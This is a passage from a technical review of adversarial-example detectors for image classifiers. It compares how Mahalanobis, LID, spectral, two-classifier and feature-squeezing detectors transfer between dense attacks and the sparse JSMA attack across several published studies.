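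The simplest SpectralDefense detector, InputMFS, fits logistic regression to the 3,072 Fourier magnitudes of a CIFAR-10 image. When Harder and colleagues trained and tested it on the same attack, its AUC was 99.7% for FGSM and about 98% for both PGD and BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps. Its AUC was only 60.9% for DeepFool and 56.1% for C&W L2. A version that used phases instead of magnitudes scored between 50% and 53% on all five attacks.

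Perturbation size probably explains much of the difference between attacks. The FGSM perturbations in these tests changed each value by 0.03, which gives an L2 length of 0.03 × √3072, or 1.66. That is about seven times the length Xu and colleagues measured for DeepFool and a third of the 4.95 they measured for JSMA. If a detector trained on FGSM responds to extra strength at high frequencies, it may respond to JSMA too, but a detector trained on C&W L2 has learned very little about any attack.

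Harder and colleagues also split the spectrum into four bands by index and concluded that attacks mainly affect the middle frequencies. For BIM, the two middle bands gave an AUC of about 98% each, and the outer two gave 54% and 59%. But if the bands follow the numbering in the formula above, the middle two contain the high frequencies. With N = 32, the highest frequency has index 16, and index 31 is the same frequency as −1, one of the lowest. The similar AUCs of the middle bands fit this reading, because a real image has the same magnitude at (l, k) as at (N − l, N − k).

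Two other detectors, LayerMFS and LayerPFS, apply the transform to the classifier's activations. LayerMFS uses the magnitudes and LayerPFS uses the phases. For DeepFool, the AUC of LayerMFS rose from 62% in the earliest layers to 95% in the last. BIM was already detectable at 97.5% in the earliest layers, and detection peaked earlier in the network for FGSM than for BIM.

Transfer between attacks varied widely. InputMFS detectors trained on one of FGSM, BIM and PGD scored at least 97.3% on the other two. LayerPFS, trained on C&W L2 and tested on DeepFool, scored 90.9%, only 1.3 points less than when trained on DeepFool. With the same training and test attacks, LayerMFS scored 33.1% and ranked most DeepFool images as less suspicious than clean ones. It scored 80.3% when trained on DeepFool, about 47 points more. A detector trained on one dense L2 attack can therefore fail badly on another.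 Harder and colleagues did not test transfer from FGSM, BIM or PGD to DeepFool or C&W, and they included no sparse attack.

### One changed pixel inside the network

A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image. With a 3 by 3 filter, each output is a weighted sum of nine neighbouring inputs, so changing one pixel by *a* alters nine outputs, each by *a* times one of the filter's weights. The next 3 by 3 layer spreads the change to 25 positions, and after L such layers it can reach (2L + 1)² positions. Networks also shrink their activation maps in later layers, so the change covers a growing share of each map. The change can also disappear, because the network sets negative activations to zero between layers.

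Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, traced how a one-pixel change spreads through a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. At each layer, they mapped how the activations differed from those of the original image. In a successful attack, the difference grew from a small spot to strongly affect more than a quarter of the last map. The vulnerability lay in a patch of the image more than in an exact pixel. When they applied a successful change to an adjacent pixel instead, it still fooled the ResNet 31.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% for a random pixel.

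Pixel changes that failed to alter the label often spread as far through the network as those that succeeded. One failed change lowered the classifier's confidence only from 100% to 99% but strongly affected the last map. In every layer, the average difference was nearly as strong for the 682 failed attempts as for the 318 successful ones. A wide disturbance in the last layers is therefore a sign that somebody changed a pixel, but not that the change fooled the classifier. Vargas and Su also had the original image for comparison, which a detector does not have.

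### The Mahalanobis detector and the effect of averaging

If a detector averages activations over all positions of a map, it may lose a disturbance confined to a few of them. The Mahalanobis detector, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, does average in this way. For each layer, the developer first computes the mean activations μ_c of the clean training images in every class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how activations vary around those means. The score of an input x with activations f(x) is

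M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

the negative squared distance to the closest class. The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ measures distance relative to normal variation. A shift of 0.5 adds 25 to the squared distance in a direction where clean images have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.25 where it is 1.

Before scoring a layer, the detector slightly alters the input to bring it closer to the nearest class, which separates normal from abnormal inputs more clearly. It then combines the layer scores as Σ αₗMₗ, where the weights αₗ come from logistic regression on clean and attacked examples. The means and covariances come from clean images alone, so the attack used in training affects only the weights and the size of the alteration.

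Lee and colleagues replace each H by W feature map with its average, citing computational efficiency. A layer with 64 maps of 32 by 32 positions has 65,536 activations, and their covariance matrix would have 4.3 billion entries. Averaging leaves 64 values, whose covariance matrix has 4,096 entries.

A disturbance of size d at m of P positions changes the average over all positions by md/P. Directly after the first 3 by 3 convolution, one altered pixel affects 9 of 1,024 positions, so averaging reduces the disturbance to 0.9% of its size. If the disturbance later covers 25 positions of an 8 by 8 map, averaging leaves 39%. Averaging also reduces clean variation, so the disturbance shrinks less relative to that variation. If clean activations vary independently across positions, averaging divides their standard deviation by √P. Averaging then acts like the flat template in the statistical model,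 whose overlap with a change in m of P positions is at most √(m/P).

Lee and colleagues tested FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and C&W but no sparse attack, so applying this argument to JSMA is an inference. There are also two reasons to doubt the simple form of the argument.

Averaging can erase dense changes too. In the first convolutional layer, before the network removes negative values, the change in a map's average depends only on the sum of the pixel changes in each colour, ignoring the edges of the image. When JSMA only raises values, its changes accumulate, and 58 changes of 0.8 add up to about 46. A dense perturbation of L2 length 1 with random signs mostly cancels, and its sum is typically about 1. JSMA could then be easier to detect from the average than the dense attack.

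The other comes from the tests by Cohen and colleagues described earlier, in which training the Mahalanobis detector on JSMA instead of FGSM raised its CIFAR-100 score on JSMA by 14 points, to 96%. If Cohen and colleagues kept the averaging step, the averaged activations still contained enough information to separate JSMA images from clean ones, but the detector trained on FGSM used it poorly.

Averaging could still contribute indirectly, through the layer weights. It dilutes a local disturbance most in early layers, where the maps are large and the disturbance is small. If FGSM is already easy to detect in those layers, as Harder and colleagues found with spectral features, a detector trained on FGSM may give most weight to the layers where JSMA is hard to detect. A detector trained on DeepFool or C&W L2 should then transfer better to JSMA, provided those attacks appear mainly in late layers.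 This is uncertain for the Mahalanobis detector, because Lee and colleagues found that low-level features of a DenseNet often separated DeepFool examples better than the final ones. Changing only the average to a maximum over positions would test the dilution argument directly.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

LID, the measure of neighbour growth introduced earlier, stands for local intrinsic dimensionality. On a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours, while on a surface it multiplies them by four. If F(r) is the probability that another data point lies within distance r, the LID at r is r · F′(r)/F(r). The LID of the point itself is the limit of this as r approaches zero. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

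LID ≈ −[ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k) ]⁻¹.

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7, while four at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. The estimate is therefore high when the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away, as they tend to be for a point outside the main body of the data.

To build the detector, Ma and colleagues compute these distances between activations in each layer, using a random batch of 100 clean images and 20 to 30 neighbours, depending on the dataset. Logistic regression then combines the LID values, one from each layer. The negative training examples include both clean images and images with random noise. The noise is Gaussian for most attacks, but for JSMA they pick as many random pixels as the attack had changed and set them to black or white. A detector trained on JSMA therefore can't succeed just by recognising isolated bright pixels.

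On a CIFAR-10 network with 26 processing stages, the convolutional and pooling stages hardly separated C&W L2 examples from the others. Separation began in the fully connected layers (stages 18 to 24), where every unit receives input from the whole preceding layer. It was by far clearest at the final softmax stage. Lorenz, in *Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, also found the last activation layers most useful for an extended form of LID on another CIFAR-10 network.

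Ma and colleagues did not publish a layer-by-layer analysis for JSMA. When trained and tested on the same attack, their combined detector reached an AUC of 95.87% on JSMA and 98.94% on C&W L2. Their theoretical explanation for high LID is that attacks can usually alter every input value and so leave the low-dimensional region that contains natural images. JSMA alters few values, so this explanation applies less well to its changes in pixel space, though one changed pixel can affect most activations in later layers.

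As described in its paper, the LID method compares whole sets of activations by Euclidean distance, without averaging over positions. This distance adds up squared changes wherever they occur, so a strong disturbance in a few positions can count as much as a weak one everywhere, as in the sum-of-squares test. LID features should therefore dilute sparse changes less than the Mahalanobis detector's averaged features do.

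### A trace that successful attacks may share

Every successful attack must change the classifier's final scores, whatever it does to the pixels. In most classifiers, the score of class j is a linear function of the activations h in the layer before, Zⱼ = vⱼ·h + cⱼ. Suppose the correct class y leads the target class t by a margin g. To reverse their order, the attack must change h by some Δh with

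(v_t − v_y)·Δh > g.

JSMA and C&W L2 must therefore both move the activations by at least g/‖v_t − v_y‖ in the direction v_t − v_y. If the margin g is 10 and the weight difference v_t − v_y has length 2, the activations must move at least 5 units. Ma and colleagues make a related claim about dimensionality, based on how well a detector trained on FGSM worked on other attacks, including JSMA.

However, this shared movement takes an image towards the region where clean images of class t already lie. Along this one direction, a photograph of a dog altered to be classified as a cat looks like a clean photograph of a cat. A detector must therefore use some feature that clean cat images lack, and the inequality does not require different attacks to share such a feature.

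The Mahalanobis score also seems to depend on something other than movement between classes. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version without class information detects FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and C&W about as well as the original. If the score works by detecting activations that are unusual for any clean image, sparse attacks may produce activations that are unusual in different directions from those produced by dense attacks.

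Low confidence is a better candidate for a shared trace. JSMA stops as soon as the label changes, and Xu and colleagues measured an average confidence of 43% for its CIFAR-10 examples. DeepFool also stops just past the boundary, as does C&W L2 when κ is zero. At the softmax stage, such images fall between the groups of confidently classified clean images, which may be why LID separated C&W examples best there. But an attacker can easily remove this trace by continuing until the classifier is confident in the wrong answer. The C&W L2 examples in the table above were made this way and have an average confidence of 98%. Ma and colleagues tested only low-confidence C&W examples and left the effect of higher confidence to future work.

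## Experiments that train a detector on one attack and test it on another

Between 2017 and 2022, six studies trained supervised detectors on one attack and tested them on others, and five of the six included JSMA. A drop in performance on JSMA doesn't by itself show that sparsity is the problem, because the same detector's performance may drop as much on a dense attack that was missing from its training. The drop on JSMA should therefore be compared with the drops on unfamiliar dense attacks.

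### Detectors trained on C&W

*Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest drop in detection performance on JSMA after training on a dense attack. The researchers trained detectors on C&W examples from CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer ResNet as the classifier. The training set had 8,000 clean images and 8,000 attacked ones, and the test set had 2,000 of each. C&W ran with κ = 0, JSMA ran with θ = 1 and γ = 0.1, and FGSM and PGD could change each value by up to 8/255. The paper does not state which norm C&W minimised, though L2 is the usual choice.

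They compared the Mahalanobis detector with one of their own, which takes the logits of two classifiers and learns to recognise when the two disagree. One is an ordinary classifier. They trained the other on images whose values they had shuffled within small blocks according to a secret key. When attacks were computed against the ordinary classifier, it classified 10% of the images correctly under both C&W and JSMA, while the second classifier got 91% right under C&W and 74% under JSMA.

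| Detector | Target attack | Accuracy, trained on target | Accuracy, trained on C&W | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | FGSM | 0.990 | 0.971 | 0.019 |
| Mahalanobis | PGD | 0.974 | 0.960 | 0.014 |
| Mahalanobis | JSMA | 0.865 | 0.695 | 0.170 |
| Two classifiers | FGSM | 0.740 | 0.553 | 0.187 |
| Two classifiers | PGD | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.038 |
| Two classifiers | JSMA | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.002 |

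The Mahalanobis rows match the sparsity explanation's prediction, with accuracy falling by less than 2 points on the two dense attacks and by 17 points on JSMA. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, an accuracy of 0.971 on FGSM means the false positive rate was at most 5.8%. If the clean test images were the same for every attack, the detector flagged between 39% and 45% of the JSMA images. After training on JSMA, it flagged at least 73%.

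However, the detector had also learned little about C&W, the attack it was trained on. Its accuracy on C&W was only 0.598, which implies a detection rate of 20% to 25% by the same arithmetic. It therefore detected JSMA about twice as often as C&W.

The two-classifier detector has the opposite weakness, losing almost nothing on JSMA but nearly 19 points on FGSM. The ordinary classifier was still correct on 56% of the FGSM images, and when both classifiers are right, they show little disagreement for the detector to use. If the test included these failed attacks, a detector that flagged all the attacked images the ordinary classifier got wrong, and no others, would score about 0.72 on FGSM and 0.95 on JSMA. These scores are close to what the two-classifier detector reached after training on each attack.

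Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, also trained detectors on C&W and tested them on JSMA, and found almost no loss. Their own detector, ML-LOO, measures how much each input value contributes to the classifier's decision. It sets one value at a time to a reference such as zero and records the drop in the probability of the predicted class c:

φᵢ = f_c(x) − f_c(x with value i masked).

Yang and colleagues observed that these contributions vary more within an attacked image than within a clean one. They measure the variation by the interquartile range, the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the φᵢ. ML-LOO also computes this range for units in hidden layers and combines the results with logistic regression.

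ML-LOO, LID and the Mahalanobis detector were trained on 1,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images and their clean originals, then tested on another 1,000 of each. The classifier was a 20-layer ResNet. One of the target attacks, the Boundary Attack, searches for a small L2 perturbation using only the classifier's decisions. Each cell below gives the AUC after training on the target attack, followed by the AUC after training on C&W.

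| Target attack | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 0.986 → 0.984 | 0.941 → 0.957 | 0.981 → 0.984 |
| DeepFool | 0.990 → 0.990 | 0.981 → 0.962 | 0.994 → 0.992 |
| Boundary | 0.990 → 0.991 | 0.967 → 0.964 | 0.997 → 0.994 |
| FGSM | 0.972 → 0.610 | 0.770 → 0.730 | 0.997 → 0.796 |

LID's AUC on JSMA was 0.002 lower after training on C&W than after training on JSMA, and the other two detectors scored slightly higher after training on C&W. On FGSM, training on C&W instead of FGSM lowered LID's AUC by 0.362 and ML-LOO's by 0.201. LID's detection rates also fell much more on FGSM. At a 5% false positive rate, it flagged 93% of JSMA images after training on C&W and 98% after training on JSMA. It flagged 17% of FGSM images after training on C&W and 82% after training on FGSM. Yang and colleagues conclude that all the methods can detect unknown attacks after training on C&W, which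 holds for JSMA but is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.610 on FGSM.

The two studies therefore disagree about the Mahalanobis detector. Both used CIFAR-10, a ResNet of about 20 layers and, apparently, C&W with κ = 0. They differ most obviously in how well the detector worked on C&W itself. Yang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.962, and Cohen and colleagues found almost the same, 0.9648, on a third ResNet. Osakabe and colleagues measured only 0.727. Their large loss on JSMA seems to have arisen because their C&W examples gave the detector little to learn from. The weights it did learn happened to work for FGSM and PGD, which are easy to detect anyway, but not for JSMA. This explanation is an inference, since nobody has repeated the experiment with C&W examples that are easier to detect.

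### The same attack at another confidence

Yang and colleagues found that the detectors trained on C&W did well on DeepFool, JSMA and the Boundary Attack, but badly on FGSM. DeepFool and the Boundary Attack limit the L2 norm and JSMA limits the L0 norm, so a shared norm does not explain the good results. But all three attacks, like C&W with κ = 0, tend to move the image just past the decision boundary into the wrong class. FGSM's single step may end well short of the boundary or far beyond it.

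In another experiment, they tested this idea more directly by training the detectors on C&W images with κ drawn at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29, then testing them on C&W images with κ = 0. The attack, norm and classifier stayed the same, and only the margin by which the wrong class won changed. Compared with training on κ = 0 images, LID's score fell from 0.990 to 0.445, which is worse than chance. The Mahalanobis detector's score fell from 0.962 to 0.641, and ML-LOO's from 0.995 to 0.711. These losses, from 0.28 to 0.55, are far larger than any loss on JSMA in the five studies.

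(The comparison assumes that the images with κ = 0 are the same as the C&W images in the first experiment. This seems safe. A fourth detector, which apparently needed no attacked examples in the first experiment, has identical scores on both sets.)

Part of the loss comes from training on a poor source attack rather than from a mismatch between the training and test attacks, as in the experiment by Osakabe and colleagues. When Yang and colleagues trained LID on the mixed values of κ and tested it on similar images, its AUC was only 0.649. High-confidence examples were easier to detect. On images with κ = 50, the same detector reached 0.816, the Mahalanobis detector 0.966 and ML-LOO 0.988. Results from a single C&W setting with κ = 0 are therefore weak evidence of how a detector would do on C&W in general, and the good results on JSMA may depend on that setting.

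### Detectors trained on FGSM

FGSM is not an L2 attack, but detectors trained on it can be used to compare JSMA with two dense L2 attacks because none of the three was in the training data.

Ma and colleagues trained detectors on a version of FGSM, using a 12-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Besides LID, they tried two older features. Kernel density measures how close an input's activations are to those of training images of the predicted class. Bayesian uncertainty measures how much the classifier's output varies when random units are switched off. They tested the detectors on JSMA, C&W L2 and two versions of BIM. BIM-a stops as soon as the label changes, while BIM-b always takes 50 steps. The table gives the transfer loss in points of AUC.

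| Feature | JSMA | C&W L2 | BIM-a | BIM-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 5.94 | 5.62 | 0.21 | 8.17 |
| Kernel density | 0.05 | 0.13 | −0.77 | 8.99 |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 94.67 |

LID's AUC fell to 89.93% on JSMA and 93.32% on C&W L2, about the same loss on each. Some of the loss on JSMA may come from the harmless noisy images in the test set, because a detector trained on FGSM had learned to ignore Gaussian noise but not the random black and white pixels in those images.

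The other two features have tiny transfer losses on JSMA because each gives one number per image. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the images, and logistic regression on a single feature can only keep or reverse that feature's ranking. A one-feature detector will therefore show almost no transfer loss in AUC, however different the two attacks are, as long as both move the feature in the same direction.

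When they move it in opposite directions, the detector fails completely. FGSM raises Bayesian uncertainty, but 50 steps of BIM push the image so far into the wrong class that uncertainty drops below that of clean images. Trained on BIM-b, the detector reached an AUC of 97.32% on that attack. Trained on FGSM, it reached 2.65%, almost exactly 100 minus 97.32. This is the worst transfer result in any of the six studies, and both attacks are dense. (Kernel density's loss on BIM-b is not a reversal, and the argument does not explain it. Ma and colleagues rescaled the test data to fit the training data, which may have played a part.)

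Cohen and colleagues ran their tests once with features from the last hidden layer and once with features from all layers, which shows where transfer loss comes from. With one layer, LID and the Mahalanobis detector each have a single feature. After training on FGSM, one-layer LID lost 0.00 points on JSMA, DeepFool and C&W on CIFAR-10, 0.20 on PGD and 0.35 on EAD. Cohen and colleagues had chosen 18 neighbours for FGSM and the first three of these attacks, 24 for PGD and 16 for EAD. On CIFAR-100 they used 10 neighbours throughout, and the loss was zero on every attack. The losses on PGD and EAD therefore come from the number of neighbours, and the fitted weights contributed nothing.

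When the Mahalanobis detector uses all layers, it has one feature per layer, and the weights on those features matter. Comparing this version with the one-layer version shows how the 14-point loss on CIFAR-100, described earlier, arises.

| Mahalanobis on CIFAR-100, tested on JSMA | Trained on JSMA | Trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer only | 90.20 | 90.20 |
| All layers | 96.44 | 82.26 |

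Adding the other layers raised the detector's score by 6 points when it was tested on the attack it was trained on, and lowered it by 8 points when it was tested on a different attack. This supports the earlier suggestion that training on a dense attack may teach the detector to rely on the wrong layers. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because a detector with fewer features can learn less from its training attack but also has fewer chances to learn something that fails on another attack.

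The next question is whether the damage is worse for a sparse attack. The study covers three detectors (LID, Mahalanobis, and NNIF with all layers) on three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers), for nine combinations, all with a 34-layer ResNet. EAD, the elastic-net attack, adds an L1 penalty to the C&W objective. This penalty tends to leave more values unchanged, so EAD should be sparser than C&W L2, though less sparse than JSMA.

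| Target attack | Norm | Average transfer loss | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | L0 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 14.2 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 11.2 | 0.4 | 19.5 |
| C&W | L2 | 12.7 | 6.2 | 20.7 |
| PGD | L-infinity | 13.7 | 7.6 | 25.6 |
| EAD | L1 | 14.6 | 0.1 | 25.1 |

JSMA had the smallest average loss, less than half that of C&W or PGD, and the smallest loss in seven of the nine combinations. The exceptions were LID and the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100, which lost less on DeepFool and EAD. These detectors scored only 51% to 63% on those two attacks even after training on them, so their scores could not fall much further. The Mahalanobis detector lost 14.2 points on JSMA, still fewer than the 20.7 it lost on C&W and the 25.6 on PGD.

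The losses don't follow sparsity in the other direction either, since EAD has the highest average. However, many attack attempts in this study failed to change the label. On the CIFAR-10 test images, EAD succeeded 48% of the time and JSMA 70%, compared with more than 94% for DeepFool and C&W. If the failed attempts stayed in the test set, they affected the scores for some attacks more than for others.

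### Testing every pair of attacks

Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, trained a detector on each attack in turn and tested it on all the others. Like the detector of Osakabe and colleagues, theirs relies on disagreement between two classifiers, but both are ordinary classifiers with different designs. For MNIST they paired a convolutional network with a fully connected one, and for CIFAR-10 they paired two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. A support vector machine, a standard method that can learn curved boundaries, uses the 20 class probabilities from the two networks to separate clean from attacked images.

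Each training set had 10,000 images, about half of them attacked. For each attacked image, the researchers chose one of the two classifiers at random and increased the distortion only until that classifier made a mistake. They also included ordinary image damage, such as Gaussian noise, which alters every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. The table gives the accuracy on JSMA and, for comparison, on DeepFool. IGSM is another name for BIM.

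| Trained on | JSMA, MNIST | DeepFool, MNIST | JSMA, CIFAR-10 | DeepFool, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target attack | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| FGSM | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| IGSM | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepFool | 0.89 | – | 0.92 | – |
| JSMA | – | 0.91 | – | 0.90 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

On MNIST, detectors trained on gradient-based dense attacks all scored lower on JSMA than a detector trained on JSMA itself. The loss was 0.14 for FGSM, 0.05 for IGSM and 0.03 for DeepFool. A detector trained on JSMA lost hardly anything on the other attacks, scoring at least 0.91 on each. JSMA was also the hardest gradient-based attack for the detector trained on FGSM, which lost only 0.05 on DeepFool and 0.01 on IGSM. These results are the best evidence, after the Mahalanobis result of Osakabe and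 colleagues, that something about JSMA itself causes trouble for detectors.

The size of the perturbations cannot explain the ranking by itself. The mean squared errors in the paper imply typical L2 lengths on MNIST of about 4.1 for FGSM, 3.1 for JSMA, 2.9 for IGSM and 2.2 for DeepFool, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A detector trained on FGSM's large changes might well miss smaller ones, but the FGSM-trained detector caught DeepFool more reliably than JSMA, even though DeepFool's changes are smaller.

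On CIFAR-10 the loss is 0.01 or less for all three dense attacks, but the JSMA in this test was unusually mild. The same calculation gives it a length of about 0.8, compared with the 4.95 that Xu and colleagues measured for targeted JSMA on the same dataset. Monteiro and colleagues let the attack produce any wrong class and stopped it as soon as the classifier made a mistake. Their result suggests that the detector can handle a JSMA that makes a few changes, but it doesn't show how the detector would handle one that alters 80 pixels.

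The noise rows allow a rough check on sparsity, because salt-and-pepper noise is sparse and Gaussian noise is dense. On MNIST, the detector trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 0.14 higher on JSMA than the one trained on Gaussian noise, but it also scored 0.12 higher on DeepFool. Most of the benefit therefore did not come from matching a sparse source to a sparse target. On CIFAR-10, the detector trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 0.02 higher on JSMA and 0.06 lower on DeepFool. These results are at most weak evidence that training on sparse examples helps detect sparse attacks.

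### Failures between dense attacks

*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) tested detectors only on dense attacks and found many failures to transfer from one to another, which suggests that the change from dense to sparse is not the main problem. The detector is a small neural network attached to a hidden layer of the classifier, so it learns its own features from the activations. The attacks were FGSM, an iterative version with either an L-infinity or an L2 limit, and DeepFool in the same two forms.

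On CIFAR-10, with a 32-layer ResNet, detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly to the other attacks, while those trained on the iterative attacks did fairly well on DeepFool. Detectors transferred well between the L2 and L-infinity forms of the same attack. Metzen and colleagues attached the detectors trained on DeepFool to a later layer than the others, which may partly explain their poor transfer.

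They repeated the test on larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with VGG16 as the classifier, and the pattern changed almost completely. The table gives accuracy.

| Trained on | FGSM | Iterative L-infinity | Iterative L2 | DeepFool L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Iterative L-infinity | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Iterative L2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
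| DeepFool L2 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

DeepFool was now the best attack to train on, and the resulting detector lost between 0.02 and 0.06 in accuracy on the other three attacks. The iterative L2 attack was the worst, and a detector trained on it lost 0.26 on the L-infinity version of the same attack. The test set had 500 clean images and their attacked copies, so chance variation of one or two points cannot explain that gap. This change of norm between two dense attacks lowered accuracy more than the change from C&W to JSMA did for the Mahalanobis detector of Osakabe and colleagues. The spectral detectors described earlier had a similar problem, in one case losing about 47 points between C&W L2 and DeepFool.

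Metzen and colleagues also varied the strength of a single attack. On both datasets, detectors trained on weak versions of an attack generally detected stronger ones, but those trained on strong versions often missed weaker ones. This may be because a stronger attack of the same kind moves the activations further in the same direction. A detector trained on the strong version can then place its threshold so far from the clean images that weak attacks stay below it.

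In one exception, on ImageNet, a detector trained on a stronger attack did better than one trained on the test attack itself. The detector trained on the iterative L2 attack with a limit of 400 (in brightness steps) only reached chance on that attack. This limit is about one brightness step per value if the images have 224 by 224 pixels, as is usual for VGG16. A detector trained with a limit of 1,200 recognised the same faint attack with an accuracy of 0.78, so the transfer loss is about −0.28. The faint examples did contain enough evidence, but the detector learned to use it only when trained on stronger examples. A similar problem may have limited the C&W training of Osakabe and colleagues, since their detector learned almost nothing from the attack it was trained on.

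### How often JSMA causes the loss

The five studies with JSMA contain 35 comparisons in which the training attack was dense and gradient-based. Eight involve a single feature, which hides most of the loss. In the other 27, accuracy or AUC fell on JSMA by more than 10 points in three comparisons, by between 5 and 8 points in seven, and by less than 5 points in seventeen. Failure is clearly the exception, although these tests are not independent, because 15 of the 27 come from Cohen and colleagues.

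Only seven comparisons trained the detector on a dense L2 attack, the case that matters most here, and that includes the C&W attack of Osakabe and colleagues, if we count it as dense L2. Their Mahalanobis detector lost 17 points when tested on another attack, and none of the other six comparisons showed a loss of more than about 3.

A detector's features alone do not predict whether it will fail. Two of the three large losses involve the Mahalanobis detector, but in tests by Yang and colleagues, the same detector gained slightly on JSMA when trained on C&W. The third involves a method that uses class probabilities from two networks, and that method lost almost nothing on CIFAR-10. In both Mahalanobis losses, the weights for many layers were chosen using examples that were either very hard to detect (C&W in one study) or very easy (FGSM in the other, with an AUC of 99.87%). Such examples give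 little basis for favoring the layers that matter for JSMA.

In two of the three cases, detectors also lost more performance on JSMA than on any unfamiliar dense attack in the same test, so sparsity may have contributed. But sparsity cannot be the general explanation, because JSMA was among the easiest attacks to detect in the tests by Cohen and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. A possible reason is that JSMA resembles different dense attacks in different ways. Its perturbations are long, like those of FGSM, and it stops just past the decision boundary, like C&W with κ = 0. A detector trained on either attack may respond to the trait that attack shares with JSMA. This would explain why detectors trained on FGSM transferred better to JSMA than to C&W, and why those trained on C&W transferred better to JSMA than to FGSM. It does not explain the Mahalanobis result of Osakabe and colleagues,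 where training on C&W worked well for FGSM and badly for JSMA.

None of these experiments varied sparsity while holding perturbation size and confidence fixed, so they can't separate the effects of the three. A cleaner test would be to run C&W L2 and C&W L0 on the same classifier with the same κ, then train a detector on the L2 examples and test it on the L0 examples. The perturbations would still differ in size, but the classifier would favor the wrong class by about the same margin in both.

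## Detectors that learn from clean inputs only

Some detectors learn only what clean images look like and flag whatever departs from that. Because they aren't trained on any attack, they can't lose accuracy by transferring from one attack to another. If such a detector catches dense attacks and misses JSMA, or the reverse, the cause must be what it measures rather than which attack examples it was trained on. These detectors are rarely fully independent of known attacks, however, because developers usually look at results on those attacks when they choose a design.

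### Simplifying an image and comparing predictions

Feature squeezing (Xu et al.) runs the classifier on each image as received and again on a simplified copy. The simplification should barely change the prediction for a clean image, so the detector flags any image whose two predictions differ a lot.

One simplification reduces the bit depth, which sets the number of brightness levels. To keep i bits, the detector multiplies each value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. With four bits, the levels are 1/15, or 0.067, apart. Both 0.40 and 0.418 round to 0.40, which erases a dense attack's change of 0.018. The same change can push a value near a rounding boundary to the next level and grow to 0.067, but this happens to only about a quarter of the values. Rounding does not alter JSMA's change from 0.40 to 1.00.

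Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. For example, a 3 by 3 window might hold the values 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, with one of the 0.50s at the centre. The median is 0.50, so smoothing leaves the centre unchanged. If JSMA raises the centre to 1.00, the median becomes 0.51, so smoothing reduces a change of 0.50 to 0.01. Averaging the window would leave a change of 0.056. If an attack instead adds 0.02 to all nine original values, the median also rises by 0.02 and smoothing removes none of the change. Real dense perturbations vary in sign from pixel to pixel, so the median does cancel part of them.

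A third simplification, non-local means, replaces each patch with an average of similar patches from a wider area. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labelled correctly after each simplification. The targeted attacks aimed at the next class in the list.

| Simplification | FGSM | C&W L2 | C&W L0 | JSMA | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |
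| 4-bit depth | 21% | 84% | 7% | 23% | 93.1% |
| Non-local means | 27% | 84% | 11% | 44% | 91.2% |
| 2 by 2 median | 38% | 87% | 88% | 84% | 89.3% |

As expected from the arithmetic, reducing bit depth undoes C&W L2 but leaves most of the damage from the two sparse attacks. A detector that relied on bit depth alone would therefore tend to miss sparse changes, even if it had never been trained on a dense attack. The median filter undoes both kinds of attack, but it lowers accuracy on clean images by more than five points.

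### Which attacks feature squeezing misses

The detector's score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, and it ranges from 0 to 2. Since a developer can't know which attack to expect, Xu and colleagues combine several simplifications and take the largest score. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of clean images exceed it. They use no attacked images to set the threshold, but they chose the combination of simplifications based on its results on the attacks.

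On CIFAR-10, the combination was 5-bit depth, a 2 by 2 median filter and non-local means. It wrongly flagged 4.9% of clean images. Each detection rate below comes from about 50 attacked images. Where two rates are given, the first is for attacks targeting the next class, and the second is for attacks targeting the class with the lowest predicted probability.

| Attack | Wrong class | Detection rate |
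|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Any | 20.8% |
| BIM | Any | 55.0% |
| DeepFool | Any | 77.4% |
| JSMA | Fixed in advance | 83.7%, 88.5% |
| C&W L0 | Fixed in advance | 98.1%, 100% |
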